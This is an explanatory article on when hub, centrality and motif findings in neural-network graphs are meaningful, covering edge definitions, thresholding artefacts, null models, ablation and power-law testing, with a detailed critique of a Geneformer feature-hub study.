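# When Centrality, Hub and Motif Findings in Neural Network Graphs Mean Anything

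## How a neural network becomes a graph

In mathematics, a graph is a set of nodes and the edges that link pairs of them. Network science studies real systems as graphs. Since the late 1990s, network scientists have graphed interacting proteins, Internet routers and brain regions. They have repeatedly reported that a few nodes, called hubs, have far more edges than the typical node, that some nodes occupy central positions, and that small wiring patterns, called motifs, occur more often than chance predicts. Many of these claims weakened under better statistics or direct experiments. Researchers now make similar claims about artificial neural networks, including large language models.

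A language model has billions of learned numbers, too many to read one by one. If a few hubs did most of the computation, anyone who wanted to understand, repair or monitor the model would know where to start. A neural network does not come with one obvious graph, so a researcher has to decide what the nodes are, what an edge stands for, how strong an edge must be to stay in, and which random graph to compare the result with. In the simplest kind of network, every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. If each of these connections counts as an edge, all neurons in a layer have the same number of edges and there are no hubs.

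### Neurons, heads and features

An artificial neuron multiplies each number it receives by a learned weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. This vector is called the residual stream. Each component reads from the stream, meaning it takes the stream as input, and writes to it by adding its output. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. An induction head, for instance, matches the current token to an earlier occurrence and copies whatever followed it. An MLP block is a layer of ordinary neurons that works on one position at a time. Because all components add to the same stream, a head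 in layer 2 can directly affect a head in layer 9, so the graph needs edges between distant layers.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. To get units with clearer meanings, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is a feature, and many features match a concept people can recognize. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, so its features can stand in for the block's computation. Attribution graphs use features as nodes and estimate how the active ones contribute to one another and to the model's output on a single input.

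The choice of node can reverse a conclusion. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits, meaning small subgraphs responsible for a behaviour, for six tasks in five models. One analysis used attention heads and whole MLP blocks as nodes (234 to 1,188 per model), and another used single MLP neurons (229,376 to 350,208). With the coarse nodes, a median of 88.6% of the circuit for one example consisted of components that recurred in at least half of the task's examples. With neurons, the median was 3.9%. But the coarse circuits were barely specific to their tasks, since removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. Removing a neuron circuit harmed its own task far more than other tasks.

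### Three kinds of edge

An edge can stand for a learned weight, for correlated activity or for a causal effect.

A graph can be built from a network's weights without running the network on any data. The connection between two neurons in adjacent layers is a single weight, which can serve as the edge value. Attention heads read and write through matrices, so a graph of heads needs a formula that reduces each pair of matrices to one number. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) uses C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖), where W is the matrix through which the earlier component writes, R is the matrix through which the later one reads, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. C is 0 when the two matrices share no directions and cannot exceed 1. It measures capacity, so a pair with a high C may still exchange nothing on a given text.

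A correlation graph is built from the network's activity. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) ran text through three models, measured the length of each head's output vector at every token, and correlated the resulting series for each pair of heads. Heads in one layer all read the same stream, so they can rise and fall together without affecting each other. The team subtracted the part of each signal that followed the overall size of the stream, which reduces the problem but cannot remove every shared influence. Shared influences also complicate the reading of hubs. *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023) points out that a node's weighted degree in a raw correlation matrix reflects how closely its signal follows the average of all the signals, so a hub may just be the most typical node.

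A causal edge from A to B means that changing A changes B. Researchers either make the change and measure the effect, or estimate the effect from gradients, which takes much less compute. Different estimation methods can disagree. Li and Subramani found that two of them produced circuits for the same task with an overlap of only 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit). Circuits that one of the methods produced for different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

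A network of six neurons shows how much the three kinds of edge can differ. Its input x is 0 or 1, equally often. Neurons A and B both copy x. Neuron S has such a high threshold that it stays at 0 for either input. Output neurons Y1, Y2 and Y3 each receive input from A with weight 1, and Y1 and Y2 also receive input from S with weight 4. B has no outgoing connections.

| Rule for an edge | Edges | Node with most edges |
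|---|---|---|
| Any nonzero weight | A to Y1, Y2, Y3; S to Y1, Y2 | A |
| Weight above 2 | S to Y1, Y2 | S |
| Correlated activity | every pair among A, B, Y1, Y2, Y3 | five-way tie |
| Output changes when the neuron goes to zero | A to Y1, Y2, Y3 | A |

The stricter weight cutoff makes a hub of a neuron that does nothing on these inputs, even though a stricter cutoff seems more careful. The correlation graph gives B as many edges as A, although B affects nothing.

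Real networks show similar gaps. Li and colleagues correlated the weight edges of their models with the activity edges and got −0.03 for GPT-2 Small, 0.00 for Pythia-160M and +0.075 for Llama-3.1-8B. The correlation was higher at some depths, such as +0.40 in the earliest third of Pythia's layers. The worm *C. elegans* allows a cleaner comparison, because experimenters have mapped both its wiring and its signalling. *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (Dvali, Seguin and colleagues, 2024) compared the wiring of 188 head neurons with a causal map from an earlier experiment, which had activated neurons with light and recorded how the others responded. The correlation between a neuron's degrees in the two graphs was only 0.22, and the graphs' densely interlinked groups of hubs had just two neurons in common. That overlap result held when the researchers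 gave both graphs the same density, though how often the experimenters had observed a neuron also influenced its signalling degree.

### How the cutoff makes hubs

Most edge rules assign a weight to every pair of nodes, and researchers then drop the weak edges. *Neuronal Graphs* (Nelson and Bonner, 2021), a primer for neuroscientists, says they either keep every edge above a set weight or delete the weakest edges until a fixed number remains. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), which proposes a brain-inspired language model, kept edges with weights of at least 1.2. This left 46,820 edges among 8,192 neurons. The degree distribution was heavy-tailed, meaning that neurons with many edges were more common than an exponential distribution allows.

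Such a tail can come from very plain data. Cantwell, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding normally distributed data creates complex networks*, gave every pair of nodes a normally distributed strength

Xᵢⱼ = √(1−2ρ) Yᵢⱼ + √ρ (Zᵢ + Zⱼ)

and drew an edge wherever X reached a cutoff t. Y is noise particular to the pair, Z is a random tendency of each node, and ρ sets how much the tendencies matter. No node is special by design. The resulting graphs still had heavy-tailed degrees, many triangles and short paths.

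This happens because a high cutoff magnifies small differences between nodes. When ρ = 0.25 and the cutoff is 1, a node whose Z is 2 has about four times as many expected edges as a node whose Z is 0. Raising the cutoff to 3 increases that ratio to about 39 for the same two nodes.

This does not make every heavy tail an artefact. Cantwell and colleagues could not produce clustering or communities that persisted in large graphs this way, and their model does not apply directly to correlation matrices. *Introduction to correlation networks* reports uneven weighted degrees in some data before any cutoff is applied. A hub claim is safer if the same nodes rank highest across a range of cutoffs. Other settings need the same check. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), the mean number of edges per feature was 1,737 under one tracing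 procedure and 343 under another.

### Degree, betweenness and other centralities

In an unweighted graph, Aᵢⱼ is 1 if nodes i and j share an edge and 0 if they do not. The degree of node i is kᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ. In a weighted graph, Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge, so degree is a sum of weights. A centrality is any score that ranks nodes by their place in the graph. *Zoo of Centralities* (Shvydun, 2025) lists more than 400 such measures and notes that no definition is generally accepted.

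A node's betweenness is the share of shortest paths between other nodes that pass through it. The usual formula is bᵢ = Σ σₛₜ(i) / σₛₜ, where the sum runs over all pairs of other nodes s and t, σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths between them, and σₛₜ(i) is the number of those that pass through i. Dividing the sum by the number of pairs turns it into a share.

Eigenvector centrality gives a node a high score if its neighbours have high scores: λxᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of A. Katz centrality adds a starting score for every node, xᵢ = 1 + α Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ, with α below 1/λ so that contributions from distant nodes fade.

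Suppose P, Q, R and S all have edges to one another, T has edges to P, Q and U, and U has no other edge.

| Node | Degree | Betweenness (of 10 pairs) | Eigenvector (top = 1) | Katz (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q | 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| R, S | 3 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 0.85 | 1.47 |
| T | 3 | 4 | 0.65 | 1.43 |
| U | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.14 |

P and Q have the highest degree. T has the highest betweenness, 4, because every shortest path from U to P, Q, R and S passes through it. P and Q score 2 each, because each gets half the credit for four pairs (R and S to T, R and S to U). T ranks below R and S in eigenvector and Katz centrality, although all three have the same degree.

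The appropriate centrality score depends on how signals move. Betweenness suits signals that take the shortest path, but a transformer component adds its output to a stream that all later components can read, so influence travels along long and short paths at once. Dvali and colleagues point out that many network measures were developed under specific assumptions about dynamics, such as the spread of a disease, and may not apply to brains. If edges point only from earlier to later layers, the graph has no loops and every eigenvalue is zero, so eigenvector centrality gives no useful ranking, though Katz centrality still works.

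### What chance would produce

A null model is a random graph or matrix that keeps some properties of the data and randomizes the rest. The simplest one joins every pair of nodes with the same probability. Almost any real graph differs from it, so finding a difference proves little.

Degree-preserving rewiring is stricter. It picks two edges at random, say A–B and C–D, and replaces them with A–D and C–B, unless one of those edges already exists. After thousands of swaps, each node has random neighbours but keeps its original degree. A researcher can then test whether betweenness, clustering or community structure exceeds what the degrees alone would produce. This method can't test the existence of hubs, because every rewired graph has the same hubs. That requires a comparison with something like shuffled weights, shuffled activity or an untrained network. In a layered model, the swaps should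 also keep every edge pointing forwards, or the null model will include graphs that the architecture rules out.

Li and colleagues' results illustrate how much a baseline can matter. They sorted GPT-2 Small's heads into communities by correlated activity and checked them against 26 heads with known roles in one grammatical task. Between 81% and 85% of those heads landed in the main community for their role, compared with 70% when the weights were random. The gap was much wider on a different agreement score that also measures how well the communities separate the roles, with 0.37 to 0.41 for the trained weights and 0.05 for the random ones.

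Which edges exist can also depend on the null model. Wang first compared head pairs in GPT-2 with randomly oriented matrices, for which the expected value of C² is 1/d in a stream of d dimensions. Averaged over three types of connection, 47% of the pairs scored significantly above chance. Wang then compared each pair with other trained pairs of the same type and the same distance between layers, and kept 1,051 of 28,512 candidates, under 4%. The first comparison is a fair test of whether training changed the wiring, while the second picks out exceptional connections. A hub count depends heavily on which comparison a researcher uses.

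### Ablation

Ablation means removing or overwriting a unit's activity and measuring what changes. The replacement value matters.

Zero ablation sets the activity to 0. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Resample ablation uses the value from another random input, and counterfactual ablation uses the value from a chosen contrasting input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes all four. In the six-neuron network, zeroing A changes the outputs when x is 1 but not when x is 0. Mean ablation sets A to 0.5 and shifts the outputs by 0.5 in both cases. Inserting A's value from the opposite input flips the outputs.

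Zero has no special meaning for most units, and setting them to zero can push a model into states it never reaches in normal use. Mean and resample ablation stay closer to normal activity. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that they delete information that varies across the dataset and preserve information that is constant. A neuron that always outputs 3 can therefore look vital under zero ablation and irrelevant under mean ablation. Counterfactuals are narrower still, because they only detect what differs between two prompts. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), swapping activity between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden finds components that distinguish the two people but misses any that only respond to the fact that each is a political leader.

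A small effect from removing a unit is weak evidence that the unit is unimportant, because other parts of the model can compensate, which *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls self-repair. A large effect needs to be compared with a control, because removing any set of parts does some harm. In Wang's test, mean ablation of a 30-head community in GPT-2 Small destroyed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy repeated sequences, while ablating random control sets with the same number of heads in each layer destroyed a median of 1.9%.

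### Early graphs of trained weights

The first studies of trained networks as complex networks had few of these checks. In *Deep learning systems as complex networks* (2018), Testolin and colleagues trained a deep belief network, an older kind of model that learns without labels, on images of digits. They then set weak weights to zero and measured degrees. In *Characterizing Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks via Complex Networks* (2021), La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues trained hundreds to thousands of small image classifiers and grouped them by accuracy. The weights alone barely distinguished accurate networks from inaccurate ones. Node strength, the sum of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, distinguished them much better, and its distribution had heavier tails in the accurate networks. However, the team obtained its range of accuracies partly by stopping training early,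 so node strength may have reflected the amount of training.

Positive and negative weights can also cancel when summed, a drawback the same group raised in *Deep Neural Networks as Complex Networks* (2022). For example, a neuron with weights of +5 and −5 has a strength of zero. That paper also derived the node strengths to expect in an untrained network, which amounts to a null model. The group's later paper, *Deep Neural Networks via Complex Network Theory* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024), criticised earlier measures for using weights alone and ignoring the input, and set out versions that sample from the training data.

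*Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks* (2025) later used a random baseline more directly. It removed all weights below the mean and counted the nodes still accessible in each layer. The count stayed constant with random weights but fell significantly in a trained network, so training had concentrated the strong connections on a subset of neurons.

### What a hub finding can support

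*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) builds graphs from the vectors that six language models use to represent their tokens. In every model, at least 99 of the 100 highest-degree tokens contain no letter or digit. This describes the vocabulary graph at the chosen cutoff, but it does not show that these tokens steer what the models write.

To count as predictive, a graph measure must forecast something, such as accuracy or an error, on cases that weren't used to choose it, and it should beat simpler predictors. A measure can predict an outcome without reflecting its cause, so showing causal importance requires an intervention with matched controls, as in Wang's test of the 30 heads.

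Even then, the mechanism may be unknown. Li and Subramani's coarse circuits mattered for most tasks, but largely the same MLP blocks mattered for all of them, which explains little about how a model does any one task. A mechanism is an account of what a node computes, from which inputs, and how later components use the result, and such an account exists for induction heads.

Safety claims based on a graph are the hardest to support. Removing a hub to disable a dangerous ability works only if the ability stays gone on new inputs and the rest of the model keeps working. Wang also deleted two directions of the residual stream in Pythia-2.8B. This destroyed 85.9% of the model's copying ability, but it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 9.7 nats. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a total loss of about 10.8 nats, so the deletion ruined the model as a whole.

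## Feature hubs in Geneformer and the scale-free dispute

Geneformer is a transformer that takes cells as input instead of text. Its tokens are genes, ranked by how active they are in the cell, and its developers trained it on about 100 million cells. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Ihor Kendiukhov, March 2026) builds a causal graph from the features of one layer and reports that a few of them are hubs.

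The features came from sparse autoencoders with 4,608 features per layer. Kendiukhov took the 4,065 features at layer 5 that fired at least 0.1% of the time, set each one to zero in turn in 20 cells of the human leukaemia line K562, and recorded how the features at layers 6, 11 and 17 changed. An edge joins a layer 5 feature to a later feature if the change in the later feature was large compared with its variation between cells and went in the same direction in more than 70% of the cells.

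This produced 1,393,850 edges. Features had a mean of 343 edges and a median of 284, and eight had none. Seventy-two features (1.8%) had more than 1,000 edges each, and the largest hub had 2,138. Kendiukhov called the distribution heavy-tailed and "reminiscent of scale-free network architectures", and suggested that a few hubs act as bottlenecks through which information must flow. The study did not fit or test any distribution. Network scientists have argued for more than two decades about how to do such a test.

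### The original claim

In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with degree k is proportional to k^−α, at least among the highest-degree nodes. This is a power law, and α is its exponent. Doubling the degree divides the share by 2^α, whether the degree goes from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. In an exponential distribution, adding a fixed amount to the degree divides the share by a fixed factor, so very large hubs are practically absent.

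*Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (Barabási and Albert, 1999) reported power laws in several unrelated networks. The exponent was 2.3 for film actors linked by shared films, 2.1 for web pages linked by hyperlinks and about 4 for the power grid of the western United States. The paper proposed that all of these power laws arise because networks grow and each new node is more likely to connect to nodes that already have many edges, a tendency called preferential attachment.

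In their model, each new node brings m edges and picks its neighbours with probability proportional to their degree. After t steps the degrees of all nodes add up to about 2mt, so a node of degree k can expect to gain m × k/(2mt) = k/(2t) edges at the next step. At this rate, a node that joined at step s has degree k = m√(t/s) at step t. A node's degree therefore exceeds k only if it joined before step m²t/k². Since nodes arrive at a steady rate, a fraction m²/k² of them did. The share of nodes with degree k is then about 2m²/k³, a power law with exponent 3.

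In their simulations, the power law depended on both growth and preferential attachment. The degree distribution became exponential when new nodes connected to existing ones at random, and every node eventually had an edge to every other when the number of nodes stayed fixed.

*Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) points out that earlier models already contained the idea of preferential attachment. Other mechanisms also produce power laws, so the common inference from a scale-free network to preferential attachment is weak. It would be weaker still for Geneformer, because a sparse autoencoder has a fixed number of features that train together, with no new nodes attaching to existing ones.

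### How to test for a power law

For years, researchers identified power laws by plotting a distribution on logarithmic axes, checking by eye for a straight line, and measuring its slope. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) showed in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* that both steps can give badly wrong results. Samples of 100 values from an exponential and from a log-normal distribution (one in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve) also looked roughly straight. When they drew 10,000 values from a power law with an exponent of 2.5 and fitted a line to the histogram, the slope gave an exponent of 1.5.

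Some research on neural networks still uses straight-line fits as evidence of power laws. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed that the importance of features follows a power law. They fitted straight lines to the logarithms of several quantities, including how often each feature fires. For firing frequency, the lines accounted for 87% to 89% of the variance, but the least-used features fired less often than the lines predicted. Clauset and colleagues warn that a line can account for much of the variance even when the data do not follow a power law.

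Their alternative has four steps, which apply to node degrees as follows.

The first is to choose a cutoff, because most power laws hold only for large values. For each candidate cutoff, a program fits a power law to the degrees at or above it and computes D = max |S(k) − P(k)|, the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data, S(k), and that of the fitted power law, P(k). The program keeps the cutoff with the smallest D. If the cutoff is too low, the fit includes degrees that do not follow the power law, and if it is too high, the fit discards usable data.

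The next step estimates the exponent by maximum likelihood, which means finding the value that makes the observed degrees most probable. For whole numbers, a good approximation is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln( kᵢ / (k_min − ½) )

where k_min is the cutoff, n is the number of nodes at or above it, and the sum runs over those nodes. The standard error is about (α − 1)/√n. On 10,000 simulated whole numbers with a true exponent of 2.5, the full version of this method gave 2.49. Clauset and colleagues recommend having at least about 50 values.

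The formula returns an exponent for any data, so the third step tests whether a power law fits. A program generates thousands of artificial data sets that follow the fitted power law above the cutoff and resemble the real data below it. It fits a power law to each set from scratch and records its D. The p-value is the share of artificial sets with a larger D than the real data. A p of 0.1 or less rules out the power law as a plausible description. A high p is weaker evidence for the power law than it seems, since small samples pass easily.

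Finally, the power law must be compared with other distributions. For each node above the cutoff, the likelihood-ratio test takes the log-probability of the node's degree under the power law and subtracts the log-probability under the rival distribution, then adds up these differences. A positive total favours the power law and a negative one favours the rival. A second p-value indicates whether the total is far enough from zero to trust its sign. The usual rivals are the exponential, the log-normal, the stretched exponential (which can have a thin or a heavy tail) and a power law with an upper cutoff that thins out the largest values.

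Clauset and colleagues applied this to 24 data sets that other researchers had described as power laws. Seventeen passed the third step. The power law fitted well and was convincingly better than every alternative in only one data set, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*. For protein interactions in yeast, they estimated an exponent of 3.1, whereas an earlier analysis of the same data had reported 2.44. Only about 204 of the 1,846 proteins were in the fitted tail, and a log-normal described them about as well. For the Internet, a power law with a cutoff fitted better than a pure one. The test ruled out a power law for the metabolic network of the bacterium *E. coli*.

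### A rough test of Geneformer's hubs

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* gives the mean and median degree, the number of features above 500 and 1,000 edges, and the degrees of the top 20, which is enough for a rough version of the test. The table compares the observed counts with three simple curves: an exponential with the observed mean of 343, and a power law and a second exponential that match the observed counts at 500 and 1,000 exactly. For the power law and the second exponential, only the last two rows are therefore predictions.

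| Edges | Features observed | Exponential, mean 343 | Power law through first two counts | Exponential through first two counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 500 | 759 | 946 | 759 | 759 |
| Above 1,000 | 72 | 220 | 72 | 72 |
| Above 1,500 | 10 | 51 | 18 | 7 |
| Above 2,000 | 2 | 12 | 7 | 1 |

An exponential distribution with a mean of 343 edges would put 23% of features above 500 edges and 5.4% above 1,000, but the study found 18.7% and 1.8%. It would also put about eight features above 2,138 edges, the observed maximum. By this comparison, the tail is thinner than an exponential's.

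The hubs also hold a modest share of the edges. The top 20 features have 32,044 edges in total, and the other 52 hubs have between 1,001 and 1,327 each. Together, the 72 hubs make up the top 1.8% of nodes and account for 6% to 7% of all edges. The top 1.8% would hold about 9% in an exponential distribution and about 26% in a power law with an exponent of 2.5.

A power law should have the same exponent throughout its tail. If N₁ features have more than k₁ edges and N₂ have more than k₂, the implied exponent is 1 + ln(N₁/N₂) / ln(k₂/k₁). For Geneformer, this exponent rises from 2.7 between the median and 500 edges to 4.4 between 500 and 1,000, 5.9 between 1,000 and 1,500, and 6.6 between 1,500 and 2,000. The maximum-likelihood formula, applied to the 20 published degrees with the lowest as the cutoff, gives 6.7 with a standard error of about 1.3. The best-known scale-free networks have exponents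 between 2 and 3.

These numbers are evidence against a few hubs dominating the graph, but they do not settle which distribution describes the tail. The comparison with a mean of 343 assumes that a single exponential covers all features, and the many features with few edges influence that mean. Above 1,000 edges, the observed counts of 10 and 2 slightly exceed the predicted 7 and 1 in the last column, but chance could easily produce so small an excess. A power law could still hold above some higher cutoff, where few features remain.

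The full list of degrees would resolve much of this, because finding a cutoff requires the whole cumulative curve and the likelihood-ratio test requires the degree of every feature above the cutoff. According to the study's data statement, the circuit graphs are public, so other researchers can run the complete procedure.

### How common are scale-free networks?

If most real networks were scale-free, it might be reasonable to expect the same of Geneformer. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested whether most are, using 928 data sets from biology, technology, transport, social life and information systems. A data set with directed edges or many snapshots in time can yield several simple graphs, so they defined categories by how many of a data set's graphs meet a condition.

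| Category | Requirement | Share of data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Super-weak | In at least half the graphs, no rival distribution beats the power law | 46% |
| Weakest | In at least half the graphs, the power law passes the goodness-of-fit test | 29% |
| Weak | As weakest, with at least 50 nodes in the tail | 19% |
| Strong | As weak and super-weak, with an exponent between 2 and 3 in at least half the graphs | 10% |
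| Strongest | As strong in 90% of graphs, and no rival wins in 95% | 4% |
| Not scale-free | Neither super-weak nor weakest | 49% |

The categories overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%. In direct comparisons, the log-normal fit better than the power law in 48% of data sets and worse in 12%; the rest were inconclusive. Even the exponential fit better than the power law more often (41%) than it fit worse (33%).

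Removing the networks of fungi and slime moulds raised the share in the strongest category only from 4% to 5%. These networks made up 28% of the collection and all of them failed, but they grow across physical space and were never likely to be scale-free. Results also varied by field, with 28% of technological networks and no social networks reaching the strong category.

Before fitting anything, Broido and Clauset discarded graphs that were too sparse or too dense to be plausibly scale-free, keeping a graph of n nodes only if its mean degree was between 2 and √n. Geneformer's graph has 4,065 source features and up to 13,824 targets (4,608 in each of three layers), for a total of up to 17,889 nodes. Each edge adds one to the degree of two nodes, so the mean degree is about 156, above the limit of 134 for a graph of this size. Geneformer's graph would therefore have narrowly failed the filter.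 Leaving out targets with no edges would widen the gap by lowering the limit and raising the mean.

Cutoffs from Broido and Clauset's 2018 preprint could be used to check whether Geneformer's hubs are stable. In an appendix, they describe turning weighted networks into simple graphs by keeping only the strongest edges, at three levels of density. For Geneformer, their formulas would keep roughly the strongest 18,000, 103,000 and 1.2 million edges, and the hub rankings could then be compared across the three graphs.

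### Looser definitions and infinite networks

Broido and Clauset's preprint drew a strong reaction in 2018. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, argued that it had looked for an unrealistically pure pattern. Real networks are noisy, and even the preferential-attachment model produces a distribution that only approaches a power law at high degrees. They proposed a broader definition, under which the share of nodes with a degree above k is

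ℓ(k) × k^−(α−1)

where ℓ is any function that changes very slowly for large k, such as a constant or a logarithm. The distribution can then have any shape at low degrees, as long as it eventually behaves like a power law.

They used three estimators that converge on the correct exponent for every distribution of this kind, given enough data. If all three estimates were below 5, they classed the network's degrees as power-law. If any estimator detected no power-law tail, they classed the degrees as not power-law, and they labelled the cases in between "hardly power-law". They admit the boundary of 5 is arbitrary. Of 35 undirected networks, 49% qualified as power-law. Of 49 directed networks, 82% qualified by incoming or outgoing edges, but only 24% by both.

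Voitalov and colleagues acknowledge that no statistical test can determine whether a finite network satisfies the broader definition, because ℓ can obscure the true tail up to any network size. They give the example of a growth model that has no power-law tail in the limit but shows no visible deviation from one until the network reaches about 10¹⁷ nodes. A network can also have a genuine power-law tail that is too rare to appear in the sample.

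Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, traced the disagreement to two ideas of what a scale-free network is. Some researchers call a network scale-free if its degree distribution would approach a power law as the network kept growing by the same rules, so failing a test at its present size means little. Others use the term to describe a particular finite network. Holme saw uses for both ideas, but noted that the first requires knowing how the network grows. Some famous theoretical results also hold strictly only for infinite networks. For example, even a barely contagious disease can reach a large part of the population in an infinite scale-free network with an exponent below 3.

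The finite version is the relevant one for Geneformer because its feature graph has no growth rule to extrapolate. An autoencoder with ten times as many features would learn a new dictionary, not simply add nodes to the old graph. The looser definition would not help the scale-free claim much either, because the exponent estimated from the top 20 features is 6.7, above Voitalov and colleagues' boundary of 5.

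Holme also endorsed the view, by then common among network scientists, that whether a distribution is heavy-tailed matters far more than whether a power law fits it. This standard is sensible for neural networks, because someone who wants to know whether a few features deserve special attention doesn't need an exact exponent. But Geneformer's published numbers give little support even for a heavy tail.

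### What an edge measures

The shape of the distribution also depends on what counts as an edge. Kendiukhov's *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), a companion paper that used the same rule, defines it in detail. For each pair of features, the effect size is

d = (mean change in the target) / (standard deviation of the change across cells)

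and an edge requires d to be above 0.5 or below −0.5. The paper describes this cutoff, and the requirement that 70% of cells agree, as "somewhat arbitrary".

The score d reflects a change's consistency more than its size. If an ablation lowers a target's activation by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.001, d is −1 and the pair gets an edge. If it lowers another target's activation by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 3, d is −0.33 and the pair gets no edge, although the average change is a thousand times larger. A feature with 2,000 edges may therefore have many tiny, consistent effects.

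A feature's degree may also depend on how often it fires. Zeroing a feature changes nothing where it was already inactive, so a feature that fires often and strongly has more opportunities to affect others. Peter and Søgaard's measurements suggest that firing frequency varies enormously within a dictionary. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* does not adjust degrees for frequency or strength, so some of its hubs may have high degrees only because they fire often or strongly.

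Twenty cells may also be too few to tell whether an average change would hold in other cells. Repeating an ablation in the same cell gives exactly the same result, so each measured change is real for that cell. But if the changes in a target followed a bell curve centred on zero, meaning no consistent effect, d would still pass the cutoff in about 3.8% of samples of 20 cells. With 13,824 possible targets, that is about 520 false edges per source feature, more than the observed mean of 343. The true number must be much lower, because the 70% rule removes many such cases and a target that is inactive in all 20 cells cannot produce a false edge, but nobody has measured it. With 200 cells, false edges of this kind would practically disappear.

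The study does not report a shuffled baseline, which would provide the missing number. One option is to flip the sign of all changes in a randomly chosen half of the cells, recompute d and count the edges that remain. This would preserve the size of the changes and the correlations between targets while destroying any consistent direction. To address busy features, a second baseline could subtract a random direction of the same length at the same positions instead of removing a feature. If random directions had a similar spread of degrees, the hubs would be weak evidence about the features themselves.

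In the companion paper, for example, Kendiukhov compared the features that responded to ablation with those that a separate correlation graph linked to earlier features. Between 91% and 95% of the responding features also appeared in the correlation graph, and Kendiukhov concluded that this validates both methods. However, the graph included 89% to 95% of all features in those layers, so features picked at random would have overlapped with it almost as much.

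### Selective and exhaustive tracing

The companion paper traced only 30 features in each of four layers, chosen because they had good labels in biological databases. Kendiukhov designed the exhaustive study to remove this selection. The companion paper reported a mean of 1,737 edges per feature and the exhaustive study reported 343, which makes it look as if well-labelled features have five times as many edges as the rest.

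Most of the gap has other causes. The 1,737 comes from dividing 52,116 edges by 30 features, but the companion paper gives 52,116 as the total for all 120 features in four layers. Its own mean for layer 5 is 1,389. Its totals also need explaining, because the counts for the four layers add up to 164,872. The selective tracing also measured effects in all 12 later layers, compared with three for the exhaustive tracing. The means per measured layer are 116 for the selective tracing and 114 for the exhaustive one.

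The two tracings also found similar numbers of edges per feature in the layers they both measured. At layer 6, the selective tracing found 191 and the exhaustive one found 171. At layer 17, they found 62 and 63. This is mildly reassuring about false edges because the selective tracing used 200 cells, but the comparison is not clean because the features also differed.

Using only 20 cells probably raised the exhaustive study's mean, although the study suggests that the small sample reduced its power to detect small effects and may have lowered the mean. Less data would make a significance test harder to pass, but the rule for counting an edge uses a fixed cutoff on the effect size, d. Fewer cells make d noisier in both directions, and far more pairs lie below the cutoff than above it, so the noise should add more edges than it removes. Tracing both sets of features in the same cells and layers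 would separate these influences.

The exhaustive tracing did uncover features that the earlier procedure could not have found. Eight of the top 20 hubs had no biological annotation, meaning that Kendiukhov found no known pathway or process that matched their genes. A researcher who studies only annotated features would miss all eight, including the third-largest hub. Selecting nodes by how easy they are to interpret has the same weakness in language models. Tracing outward from a few chosen nodes can also distort a graph in other ways, which matters for attribution graphs.

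The study also concludes that unannotated hubs dominate the graph, but the numbers do not support this. Of all 4,065 features, 46.2% had no annotation, so a random set of 20 would contain about nine unannotated features. The top 20 hubs contained eight, and the two largest had annotations. Being a hub seems roughly unrelated to having an annotation.

The largest hub also depends on the choice of dictionary, not just on the model. In the companion paper, it was a layer-0 feature related to the organization of the Golgi apparatus, with 8,028 edges. When Kendiukhov then traced the same model on the same cells using autoencoders trained on a wider range of tissues, the largest hub was a feature for histone modification, with 2,146 edges. The two graphs covered different numbers of layers, so their edge counts are not comparable.

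### Redundancy

If hubs were bottlenecks, other features could not easily take over their work. Yet the title of the exhaustive study announces "massive redundancy", meaning that features overlap in what they contribute. The evidence comes from eight groups of three features, seven of them made up of features from the same biological process. Kendiukhov ablated the features of each group separately, in pairs and all together, in 200 cells, and computed

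R = |d_ABC| / ( |d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C| )

where d_ABC is the effect of removing all three. If the effects simply added up, the study assumes, R would be 1. The mean was 0.59 for groups from one process, and 0.74 for pairs. The joint effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects in only 7 of 5,000 cases. Kendiukhov concluded that redundancy deepens as more features are removed.

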